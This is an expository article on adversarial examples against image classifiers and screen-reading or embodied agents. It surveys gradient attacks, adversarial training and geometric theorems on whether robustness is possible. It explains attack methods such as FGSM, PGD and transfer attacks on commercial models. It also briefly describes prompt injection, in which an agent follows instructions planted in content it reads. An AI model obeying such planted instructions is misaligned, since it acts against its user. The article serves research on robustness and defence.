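# Are adversarial examples unavoidable for AI agents with high-dimensional sensory input?

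## What an adversarial example is, and four meanings of "unavoidable"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an AI system gets it wrong. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the values in the picture by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had coined the term a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after they found such an alteration for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

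Newer systems have the same weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

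Several theorems imply that adversarial examples must exist whenever an input consists of very many numbers, as an image does. Other theorems, and some measurements, suggest that real images may be an exception.

### Dimension, distance and the attacker

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension, n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so the size of a change to a value is often written as a fraction such as 8/255.

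The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Per-pixel distortion (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by n. If every value of a 224-pixel image shifts by 8/255, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.031, the ℓ2 norm is about 12.2 and the MSE is about 0.001. If every value of a larger image shifts by the same amount, the ℓ∞ norm and the MSE stay the same, but the ℓ2 norm grows with √n. A claim about what happens "in high dimension" can therefore reverse depending on which measure an author holds fixed.

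The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. It is part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. The American standards agency NIST (2025) likewise sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. Some attackers do not need to hide their changes. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, mentions printed stickers and coloured spectacles that fool recognition systems. These changes are not small in any of the norms above, and most of the theorems do not cover them.

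### How many tiny changes add up

Why should a change too small to see have any effect at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest classifier there is. A linear classifier multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products, and picks one label if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Suppose an attacker adds η_i to each value, with no η_i larger than ε in either direction. The total then moves by Σ w_i η_i. To move it as far as possible, the attacker gives every η_i the full size ε and the same sign as its weight. Each term becomes ε|w_i|, nothing cancels, and the total moves by

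ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight. The budget per value stays the same however large the image, and the shift grows in proportion to n.

Take n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255. Each value contributes about 0.0003. Together they move the total by 47.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin flip decides the sign of each η_i, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the square root of Σw_i². When all weights are equal in size, it is 0.12, which is smaller than 47 by a factor of √n, or 388. A tester who tried a million random patterns at full strength would hardly ever see a shift above 0.6 and would reasonably report that the classifier was stable.

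This also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the labels curves only mildly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that under this condition a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label. They also showed that an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the minimum length, and so keeps most of the advantage. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the gap in practice. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, while random noise caused no errors at size 0.1 and errors on 5% of the digits at size 0.3.

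But the linear argument has a flaw. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the ordinary total, Σ w_i x_i, also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so raising n does not increase the attack's effect relative to that total. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied n by more than 50, but fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits still took the same visible amount of change. They also built two classes of image, one with a black right half and one with a white right half, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because changing its answer requires repainting that half.

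Tanay and Griffin are right that a large n alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, but a toy task from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, shows how it can contribute. The label is +1 or −1, and each of n input values independently agrees with it 51% of the time. Adding up the values gives a surplus of about 0.02n on the correct side. With 100 values, chance variation often outweighs that surplus, and the sum is right less than 60% of the time. With 150,528 values, it is practically never wrong. But an attacker who may shift each value by 0.5 can move the sum by 0.5n, 25 times the surplus. Both quantities grow with n, as Tanay and Griffin say, but the attacker still succeeds because the signal in each value is smaller than the allowed shift. A large n lets a classifier be accurate using such weak signals. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier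 for this task is open to attack, and that random noise leaves the summing rule unharmed. A simple nonlinear step, rounding every value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding, prevents the attack.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly around any given image, so small changes to the input would add up as they do in a linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly, and it failed. An image and its adversarial counterpart lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the attack direction than along random ones. The argument therefore shows how invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish that this is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks.

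### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

In a deep network, the counterparts of the weights' signs are the signs of the gradient, which describes how the loss, a number measuring the network's error, responds to a small change in each pixel. Training already computes how the loss responds to each internal parameter, so that the parameters can be adjusted to lower it, and the same method works for pixels. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by repeated queries, or can compute it on a substitute model and hope the resulting attack also works on the target, which it often does.

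Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of changes the threat model allows, L is the loss, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the correct label. The inner step searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training image, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. The two steps repeat throughout training, with each new attack aimed at the updated network. Training on random noise instead does not give similar protection. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit-reading network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random shifts of ±ε left it at 86.2%.

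If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would be a guarantee. But gradient methods find a damaging change without proving that it is the worst one. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within the budget. For a given model, this figure can only fall as attacks improve.

### Three ways to define the error

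The phrase "gets it wrong" has three meanings in the literature, which *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes. In what follows, x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f is the classifier and c is the ground truth.

- Prediction change: the classifier's answer moves, f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Error region: the answer is wrong for the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′).
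- Corrupted instance: the answer is wrong for the original input, f(x′) ≠ c(x).

The three definitions agree when the classifier was right about x and the alteration doesn't change the true label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) notes that both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate classifier and an invisible change. Experimenters can therefore mostly ignore the difference. In any case, nobody has true labels for the altered images, which is why *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition "typically not measurable" and adopts the corrupted-instance one.

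In theorems, the choice of definition can make a large difference. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed rules of the form "answer yes if all of these features are present" on inputs made of random bits. Say the true rule needs 4 features and the learned rule needs 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's prediction, but at most 5 to reach an input where it is wrong. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, since it makes no errors. Under the other two definitions it can have many, at inputs so close to a real border between classes that a small change alters the true answer and the classifier correctly changes its answer too.

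### From classifiers to agents

An agent acts on what it perceives. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that operate computers and phones, describes how an agent uses its goal, its current view of the interface and some memory to pick the next click, scroll or keystroke. The view may be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or both. A screen-reading agent works from screenshots, and a single full-HD screenshot (1920 by 1080 pixels) contains about 6.2 million numbers, about 40 times the 150,528 used above. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) explicitly contrasts screen-reading agents with command-line agents, which receive text. An embodied agent, such as a robot or a driverless car, acts in the physical world through sensors and motors. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.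 For all these agents, a wrong label matters only if it leads to a wrong action.

### What "unavoidable" can mean

People who call adversarial examples unavoidable may be making any of four claims:

1. No classifier could avoid them.
2. A robust classifier exists, but nobody could feasibly learn it.
3. Present training does not find a robust classifier, though a better method might.
4. Nobody can make an agent safe if it is built on a fallible classifier.

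Claims 1 to 3 condense a list in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), which treats a shortage of training data and a shortage of computing power as separate obstacles. For a given task and attacker's budget, at most one of the three can be the explanation. The budget has to be part of the claim because an attacker with a large enough budget can turn any image into any other, which makes the first claim trivially true.

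Each claim needs very different evidence. Claim 1 needs a proof that covers every possible classifier, and the usual tool is concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that is not tiny. A single robust classifier would refute the claim, and Bubeck and colleagues and Nakkiran both suggest that human vision is one. Such a proof would also show only that damaging inputs exist within the budget. Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding them may still be infeasible.

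An old disagreement in AI safety lies between claims 2 and 3. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* revisits a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that no realistic amount of computing power would remove these flaws from networks. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

Claim 4 is about a whole system, and it neither implies the other claims nor follows from them. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) assumes that an agent will sometimes misread its screen, so it adds a separate check on what the agent is about to click and its reasons for clicking, and blocks the click if either looks risky. If checks like that work against an attacker who knows about them, an agent could be safe even though claim 1 is true of its vision. An agent with perfect vision could still be unsafe. In a prompt injection, an attacker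 plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent reads them correctly but follows them as though they came from its user.

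## Theorems that apply to every classifier

Every classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point of a region lies close to the region's edge, unless the region takes up most of the space. This holds for regions of any shape, so a proof that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples needs no assumptions about how the classifier works and can cover networks that nobody has built yet.

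### Why nearly every point is near an edge

The effect is easiest to see on the unit sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from a centre. In n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. A cut where the first coordinate is zero divides the sphere in half, and a point's distance from the cut is roughly the size of its first coordinate. In three dimensions, 99% of the points lie more than 0.01 from the cut. In 150,528 dimensions, the number in a 224 × 224 colour image, only about one point in 10,000 lies that far away. The direction of the cut makes no difference, since a sphere looks the same from all sides.

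Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the standard definition. A set's ε-expansion contains every point within ε of the set. The concentration function, α(ε), is the largest probability that can lie outside the ε-expansion of a set holding at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(ε) falls quickly towards zero as ε grows.

The region that a network labels "cat" may have any shape. To handle arbitrary shapes, the proofs use an isoperimetric inequality, which is a lower bound on how much a set of a given size grows when it is expanded by a given distance. The oldest example is that, in ordinary space, a ball has the smallest surface of all bodies with the same volume. Paul Lévy's version for the sphere states that a set covering at least half the sphere, once expanded, is at least as large as a hemisphere expanded by the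 same distance. An irregular region the size of a hemisphere has a larger boundary, so it grows faster.

### The proof on the sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used this geometry to prove a theorem about classifiers. They assume the inputs of each class lie on the sphere with some probability density. V is the maximum of that density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread this way has V = 1, and a class that occupies a fraction f of the sphere has V of at least 1/f.

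Let c be a class whose region, the set of points that the classifier labels c, covers at most half the sphere. Every class except possibly one meets this condition.

1. The complement of the region, where the classifier gives some other label, covers at least half the sphere.
2. Expand the complement by ε. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now covers at least as much as an expanded hemisphere, which is at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
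3. A point of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and every point within ε has the label c too. Safe points therefore lie outside the expanded complement, and they cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. The class can place at most V times that much probability on the safe points.

A random point of class c is therefore either misclassified from the start or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

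1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

Take V = 1 and ε = 0.05, a move of about three degrees along the surface. For n = 100, the formula gives an exposed share of 45%. This is uninformative because the complement alone covers half the sphere, and the true figure for a hemisphere is about 69%. For n = 3,072, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the formula gives 98.7%. For n = 150,528, the safe share is about 10⁻⁸², so practically every point is exposed.

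V = 1 is an odd case because the class fills the whole sphere but the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to it, so at least half of the class's points are misclassified even without an attack. In a more natural example, two classes each fill one hemisphere evenly, and the classifier cuts exactly between them. It makes no mistakes without an attack and V is 2, but for n = 3,072 at least 97.3% of the points still have an adversarial example within 0.05.

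But the true label also changes at that cut, so the classifier labels the altered point correctly. Shafahi and colleagues still count this as a success for the attacker because they use the corrupted-instance definition. Their theorem therefore covers even perfect classifiers, but it does not by itself imply that a classifier has made a mistake.

### Images as points in a cube

Images do not lie on a sphere. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and no single shape plays the part of the hemisphere there. Shafahi and colleagues get round this with a detour through the bell curve. Draw n independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and replace each by its percentile, written as a fraction. The results spread evenly over the cube, and the replacement never stretches a distance by more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4. For Gaussian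 data an exact isoperimetric inequality exists, in which the slowest-growing sets are those on one side of a flat cut. Carried over to the cube, it shows that a random point of class c is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class, equal to 1 for an even spread. The classifier must again give the class at most half the space.

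The original paper prints the exponent as −2πε². Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noticed the error and rederived the formula from the proof. The misprint makes the statement false. For example, if a classifier divides images by total brightness and a class is spread evenly over the cube, then in high dimension, at ε = 2, the printed upper limit on safe points is less than half the actual number.

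The input dimension does not appear in the formula, but it matters all the same. With U = 1, a change of ℓ2 length 1 is enough to expose 99.3% of points in a cube of any dimension. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of that length shifts a typical value by 0.036, or nine of the 255 steps that an image file can record. In a 224-pixel colour image it shifts a typical value by 0.0026, less than one step. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the dimension visible by writing the bound in terms of per-pixel distortion γ = ε²/n:

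1 − U·exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ)).

If γ and U stay fixed, the bound approaches certainty as n grows. But U may also grow with n. If every value in a class is confined to 99% of its possible range, U exceeds 10⁶⁵⁷ for a 224×224 color image. With a budget of 8/255 for every value (an ℓ2 length of 12.2), the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds 10²⁰⁴.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result, that at least one point of the class has an adversarial example if the part of the cube where the class occurs has a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²). Because this condition depends only on volume, the result holds even if the density has a few extreme peaks.

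### Why the cube theorem says little about ℓ∞ changes

Most experiments use the ℓ∞ norm, typically with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The cube formula also holds for that norm, because a change of ℓ2 length ε cannot alter any single value by more than ε. But the formula gives a negative probability at ε = 0.031, and an ε above 1 is meaningless when values run from 0 to 1. With U = 1 and ε = 0.031, a tighter version of the bound gives 53% in any dimension.

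A simple classifier shows that this bound cannot be improved much. Suppose the classifier uses a single value in the image and assigns class c if that value is above 0.5. If class c is spread evenly over the cube, half its points are misclassified before any attack. An attacker may shift all 150,528 values by 0.031, but only one of those shifts has any effect, and it exposes a further 3.1% of the cube. In total, 53.1% of the cube is misclassified or open to attack, which is almost exactly the bound. Tiny shifts add up only against a classifier that combines many values. Real networks do this, and ℓ∞ attacks on them work very well, but no theorem about all classifiers on the cube can explain that success.

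An attacker might instead change a few values by any amount. For this case Shafahi and colleagues use an inequality of Michel Talagrand's and obtain a probability of at least

1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n)

that changing at most k values is enough. With U = 1, reaching 99% takes 128 of the 3,072 values in a 32-pixel image, which is 4.2% of them. In a 224-pixel image it takes 893 values, or 0.6%. The number grows as √n, so the fraction shrinks as images get larger.

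*Image Classifiers Can Not Be Made Robust to Small Perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a theorem that counts every possible image of a given size equally and allows any way of labelling them. For every label but one, which might cover more than half of all images, an attacker can change the label of all but a tiny fraction of the images that carry it. The change needed is tiny compared with the greatest possible distance between two images, if distance is measured by the number of altered pixels or in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem guarantees only that a change comparable to that greatest distance is enough. The title is broader than the theorem, because nearly all possible images look like television static. The theorem is consistent with a classifier that is fragile on static but robust on every real photograph.

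### How a few errors put most inputs near an error

Another group of theorems starts from the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial task for this purpose. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point came from. Their theorem concerns the inner sphere. If the classifier's accuracy there is p, then the average ℓ2 distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

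Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 for n = 500 and 0.006 for n = 150,528. The reason is again isoperimetric. To keep its errors as far as possible from everything else, a classifier should gather them in a cap around one pole. But in high dimension almost all of the sphere lies near the equator, and a cap holding 1% of the surface reaches nearly that far.

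Their trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. With n = 500, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gradient attacks still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attacks stayed on the sphere, so the altered points still belonged to the original class. With n below 100, the same attacks found no errors. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of various sizes. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters.

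The formula also implies that even a modest gain in robustness requires a far lower error rate in this setting. For n = 500, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises the maximum average distance from 0.10 to only 0.23.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that it holds even for an optimal one. A perfect classifier for this task only has to measure a point's distance from the centre and set the threshold at 1.15, after which no change shorter than 0.15 has any effect. Gilmer and colleagues trained a perfect network. It squares and adds its internal values, which suits a task about distance, and with unlimited training data it reached a state with provably no errors. With a million training points, its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion, but well over half of the 500 coefficients that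 define its boundary lay outside the range needed for perfection. When the team started from a perfect network and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell and adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument to every concentrated space. In such a space, all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within a distance b of any set that contains at least half of them. The proof first shows that if the error rate is higher than α(b), at least half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would make up more than half of the total, so by concentration some errors would lie within b of one of them, which is a contradiction. The second step expands the set of inputs within b of an error once more, which covers nearly all inputs.

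The theorem gives concrete distances for normal Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces in which α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for two constants k₁ and k₂. Examples include the uniform distributions on the sphere and in the cube, and Gaussian data if distances are scaled appropriately. On the unit sphere with n = 150,528, if a classifier has a 1% error rate, at least 99% of all points lie within 0.015 of a point it misclassifies.

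A similar result holds for inputs made of independent values, if distance means the number of values changed. For images with 150,528 independent values and a classifier with the same 1% error rate, changing at most 1,177 values, or 0.8% of the total, is enough to turn 99% of images into ones the classifier gets wrong. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this number does not apply to real images.

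### The "no free lunch" theorem

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar result through the cost of moving probability around. The theorem assumes that each class satisfies an inequality due to Talagrand. Let μ be the distribution of the class and ν any other distribution. W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance over which one has to move probability to turn one into the other in the cheapest way. KL(ν‖μ), the relative entropy, measures how surprising samples from ν would look to someone who expected μ. The assumption is that

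W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)),

where σ plays the role of the natural noise level in the class. Gaussian data satisfy it, and so do even distributions on a sphere and anything one can produce from these without stretching distances too much.

The proof is short. Let e be the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, and s the share that survives every change up to length ε. Restrict μ to the errors, and the relative entropy of the result is ln(1/e). Restrict μ to the survivors, and it is ln(1/s). One can therefore carry the errors to the whole class, and from there to the survivors, at a total cost of at most the right-hand side below. Since every survivor is more than ε from every error, the cost is also at least ε:

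ε ≤ σ√(2·ln(1/e)) + σ√(2·ln(1/s)).

With an error rate of 1% and ε = 6σ, at most 1.2% of the class can still be classified correctly under attack. If the data are independent Gaussian values in 150,528 dimensions, 6σ is only 1.5% of an input's typical distance from the class average. Here too, robustness improves slowly with accuracy. With an error rate of one in a million, the same 1.2% limit applies at ε = 8.2σ.

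Dohmatob obtains the bounds of Gilmer and colleagues as a special case. His version for ℓ∞ changes, in which the shift needed per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in n dimensions, is false. Consider Gaussian data with σ = 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and a classifier that errs only when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Dohmatob's formula implies that shifts of 0.1 per value can cause errors on practically every input, but 98.7% of inputs are still classified correctly because the attacker must push the first value past 2.33.

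The guarantee also weakens as σ grows. In a Gaussian class that varies more in some directions than in others, σ must be at least as large as the spread in the widest direction, so one direction of strong variation is enough to make the guarantee weak. Handwritten digits vary unevenly in this way, and Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region along their direction of greatest variation. The region contained 1% of the digits, but its average distance from a random digit was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The network's errors were about five times closer than its error rate required, and a theorem about all classifiers cannot explain that difference.

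### Images generated from random numbers

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, but image generators approximate it. Such a generator turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator of this kind, that its random numbers are Gaussian, and that it is smooth: moving the list by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, a change of length η or less alters the classifier's answer for a share of at least

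1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2).

The proof applies the earlier argument to the list of random numbers. The lists with any given label form a region, and the lists outside that region have at least half of the total probability. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most lists are therefore close to a list with another label. Because of smoothness, the two corresponding pictures are also close. Setting η = 2L gives 83%.

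The dimension that matters in this theorem is d, not the number of pixels, so a picture generated from 100 numbers has d = 100 at any resolution. If pictures are scaled to a typical length of √d and L is 1, a change of length 2 is about 20% of a picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The generator can also produce the altered picture, so attackers can restrict themselves to natural-looking images.

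Fawzi and colleagues show that the bound is exact when the boundaries between labels are flat in the space of lists and the generator stretches distances uniformly. Other boundaries can make a classifier far more vulnerable. With d = 100, a move of 0.05 is enough to change the answer for 4% of lists if one flat cut separates two equally common labels, but for more than 99% if the labels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard.

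If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, the share of images for which the same change fools both is at least the bound above minus 2δ. This would explain why attacks built on one model often work on another. One possible defence replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator could have made and classifies that image instead. An attacker who can use images outside the generator's range then needs a change at least half as large as an attacker restricted to generated images.

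Actual networks are much more vulnerable than the theorem requires, which leaves much room for improvement. The team fitted a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Under their bound, a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length is enough to alter the classifier's answer for at least a quarter of the images. For the best network they tested, which had undergone adversarial training, the corresponding size was 0.83% for changes that stay within generated images and 0.20% for arbitrary changes. The bound is 12 times the first figure and 50 times the second. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% and the measured figures were between 0.4% and 3.3%.

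The theorem also applies to people, since human vision assigns labels to images. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if a smooth generator with a very large d describes natural images correctly, then tiny changes must alter what people see in most of them. Anyone who believes adversarial examples are inevitable must therefore either accept that people are this vulnerable or deny that such a generator describes natural images, which removes the theorem's premise.

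### Classifiers that survive noise and fail under attack

A linear classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberate attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, built a model in which such a classifier is also right on nearly every input. They first consider one input at distance ε from a flat boundary. A random change, drawn evenly from all changes of length up to δ, crosses the boundary with probability at most

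½·(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072, and changes up to ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one, this is one in ten million.

The full model has two classes, each inside a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2ε apart, so the balls overlap when ε is small, and the classifier cuts halfway between the centres. In high dimension, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so nearly every input is on the correct side of the boundary and about ε from it. If the balls are evenly filled, with ε = 0.05 and n = 3,072 dimensions, the classifier is right on at least 98.9% of inputs, and at least 98.9% have an adversarial example within 0.1. But a random change of length up to 0.1 causes an error at most 4.2% of the time, and that figure falls exponentially as n grows.

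Sutton and colleagues also prove that the gradient points straight at the boundary in this model, so the attack is easy to compute. A change that pushes one input clearly across the boundary will, with high probability, push another input of the same class across too. Similar results hold for other data distributions and for moderately curved boundaries. However, these theorems cover only one plausible kind of classifier.

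Experiments support the direction of the claim, but the flat-boundary formula greatly underestimates how often random noise succeeds. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In a typical pair, about 90% of test images had a small adversarial change. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, and at least one succeeded on only 2.6% of the images when the random changes were up to five times as long as the adversarial one. With random changes up to ten times as long, this rose to 41%, but the formula predicts about 0.02%. Either the boundaries of these networks are not flat, or the attack missed shorter adversarial changes, which would make the true ε smaller. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, resisted noise better. The attack succeeded on 94% of the images for one network and 97% for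 another, while random changes ten times as long succeeded on 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

### The assumptions side by side

The table uses the three definitions of an adversarial example from the previous section. "Any" classifier includes those that nobody knows how to train.

| Result | Data assumed | Classifier assumed | Norm or distance | Notion of adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
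| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | On a sphere, with density at most V times an even spread | Any that gives the class at most half the sphere | Distance along the surface; also holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Corrupted instance |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | In a cube, with density at most U | Any that gives the class at most half the cube | ℓ2, or number of values changed; very weak for ℓ∞ | Corrupted instance |
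| Dai and Gifford | Every possible image, counted equally | Any; one label may be exempt | ℓ2, or number of pixels changed; no small-change guarantee for ℓ∞ | Prediction change |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread on two concentric spheres | Any that makes some errors | ℓ2 | Error region |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space, including normal Lévy families | Any with an error rate above α(b) | The distance in which the space is concentrated | Error region |
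| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | Any that makes some errors on the class | Distance along the data surface, or ℓ2; the ℓ∞ version fails | Corrupted instance |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator fed with Gaussian numbers | Any in which no label covers more than half of the images | Any norm in which the generator is smooth | Prediction change |
| Sutton and colleagues | Two overlapping balls with limited density; more general data in later results | Flat or moderately bent boundary | ℓ2 | Corrupted instance |

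## Why the theorems may not apply: objections and counter-theorems

Most of these theorems hold for every classifier, so a better network design cannot get around them. Critics have questioned the theorems' assumptions about the data and their definitions of a successful attack.

### Classes that fill a tiny part of the space

The bounds of Shafahi and colleagues weaken when a class occupies a small region. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved two theorems about such classes in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. A class is localized, with constants C, ε and δ, if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has volume at most C·exp(−nε). Pal and colleagues call this property "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed it "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

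According to the first theorem, a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localized. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands every change of ℓ2 length ε on all but a fraction δ of them.

1. For at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ withstands every such change. Let A be the region with that class's label, and let A⁻ be the part of A where every point within ε is also in A. The surviving inputs all lie in A⁻.
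2. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality concerns E + F, the set of all sums of a point of E and a point of F. It states that Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n).
3. Let E be A⁻ and let F be a ball of radius ε. Their sum fits inside A. Since A fits inside the ball of radius 1, Vol(F)^(1/n) is at least ε·Vol(A)^(1/n).
4. Rearranging gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

So A⁻ is the small set that the definition requires. If there are K equally common classes, each is localized, with Kδ in place of δ. For example, if there are ten classes and the classifier fails under attack on 1% of inputs, each class must have at least 90% of its probability in such a small set.

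The first theorem rules out very little, because nearly any class meets its condition for being localized. With n = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, A⁻ must take up at most 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of A, which is the share of a ball of radius 1 that a ball of radius 0.99 takes up. Pal and colleagues assume that no input lies within 0.1 of the ball's surface, which keeps attacked inputs inside the ball. Unless the region A is itself minute, that assumption already makes every class localized for any ε up to 0.1, whether or not a robust classifier exists.

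The second theorem is more useful. Pal and colleagues require the classes' sets to be well separated as well as small, because two classes could otherwise occupy the same small set. At most a share γ of each class may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier then exists that withstands every change of length ε on at least 1 − δ − γ of inputs. It gives label k to every point that is within ε of class k's set S_k and more than ε from all the other sets. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, then after a change of length ε it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same.

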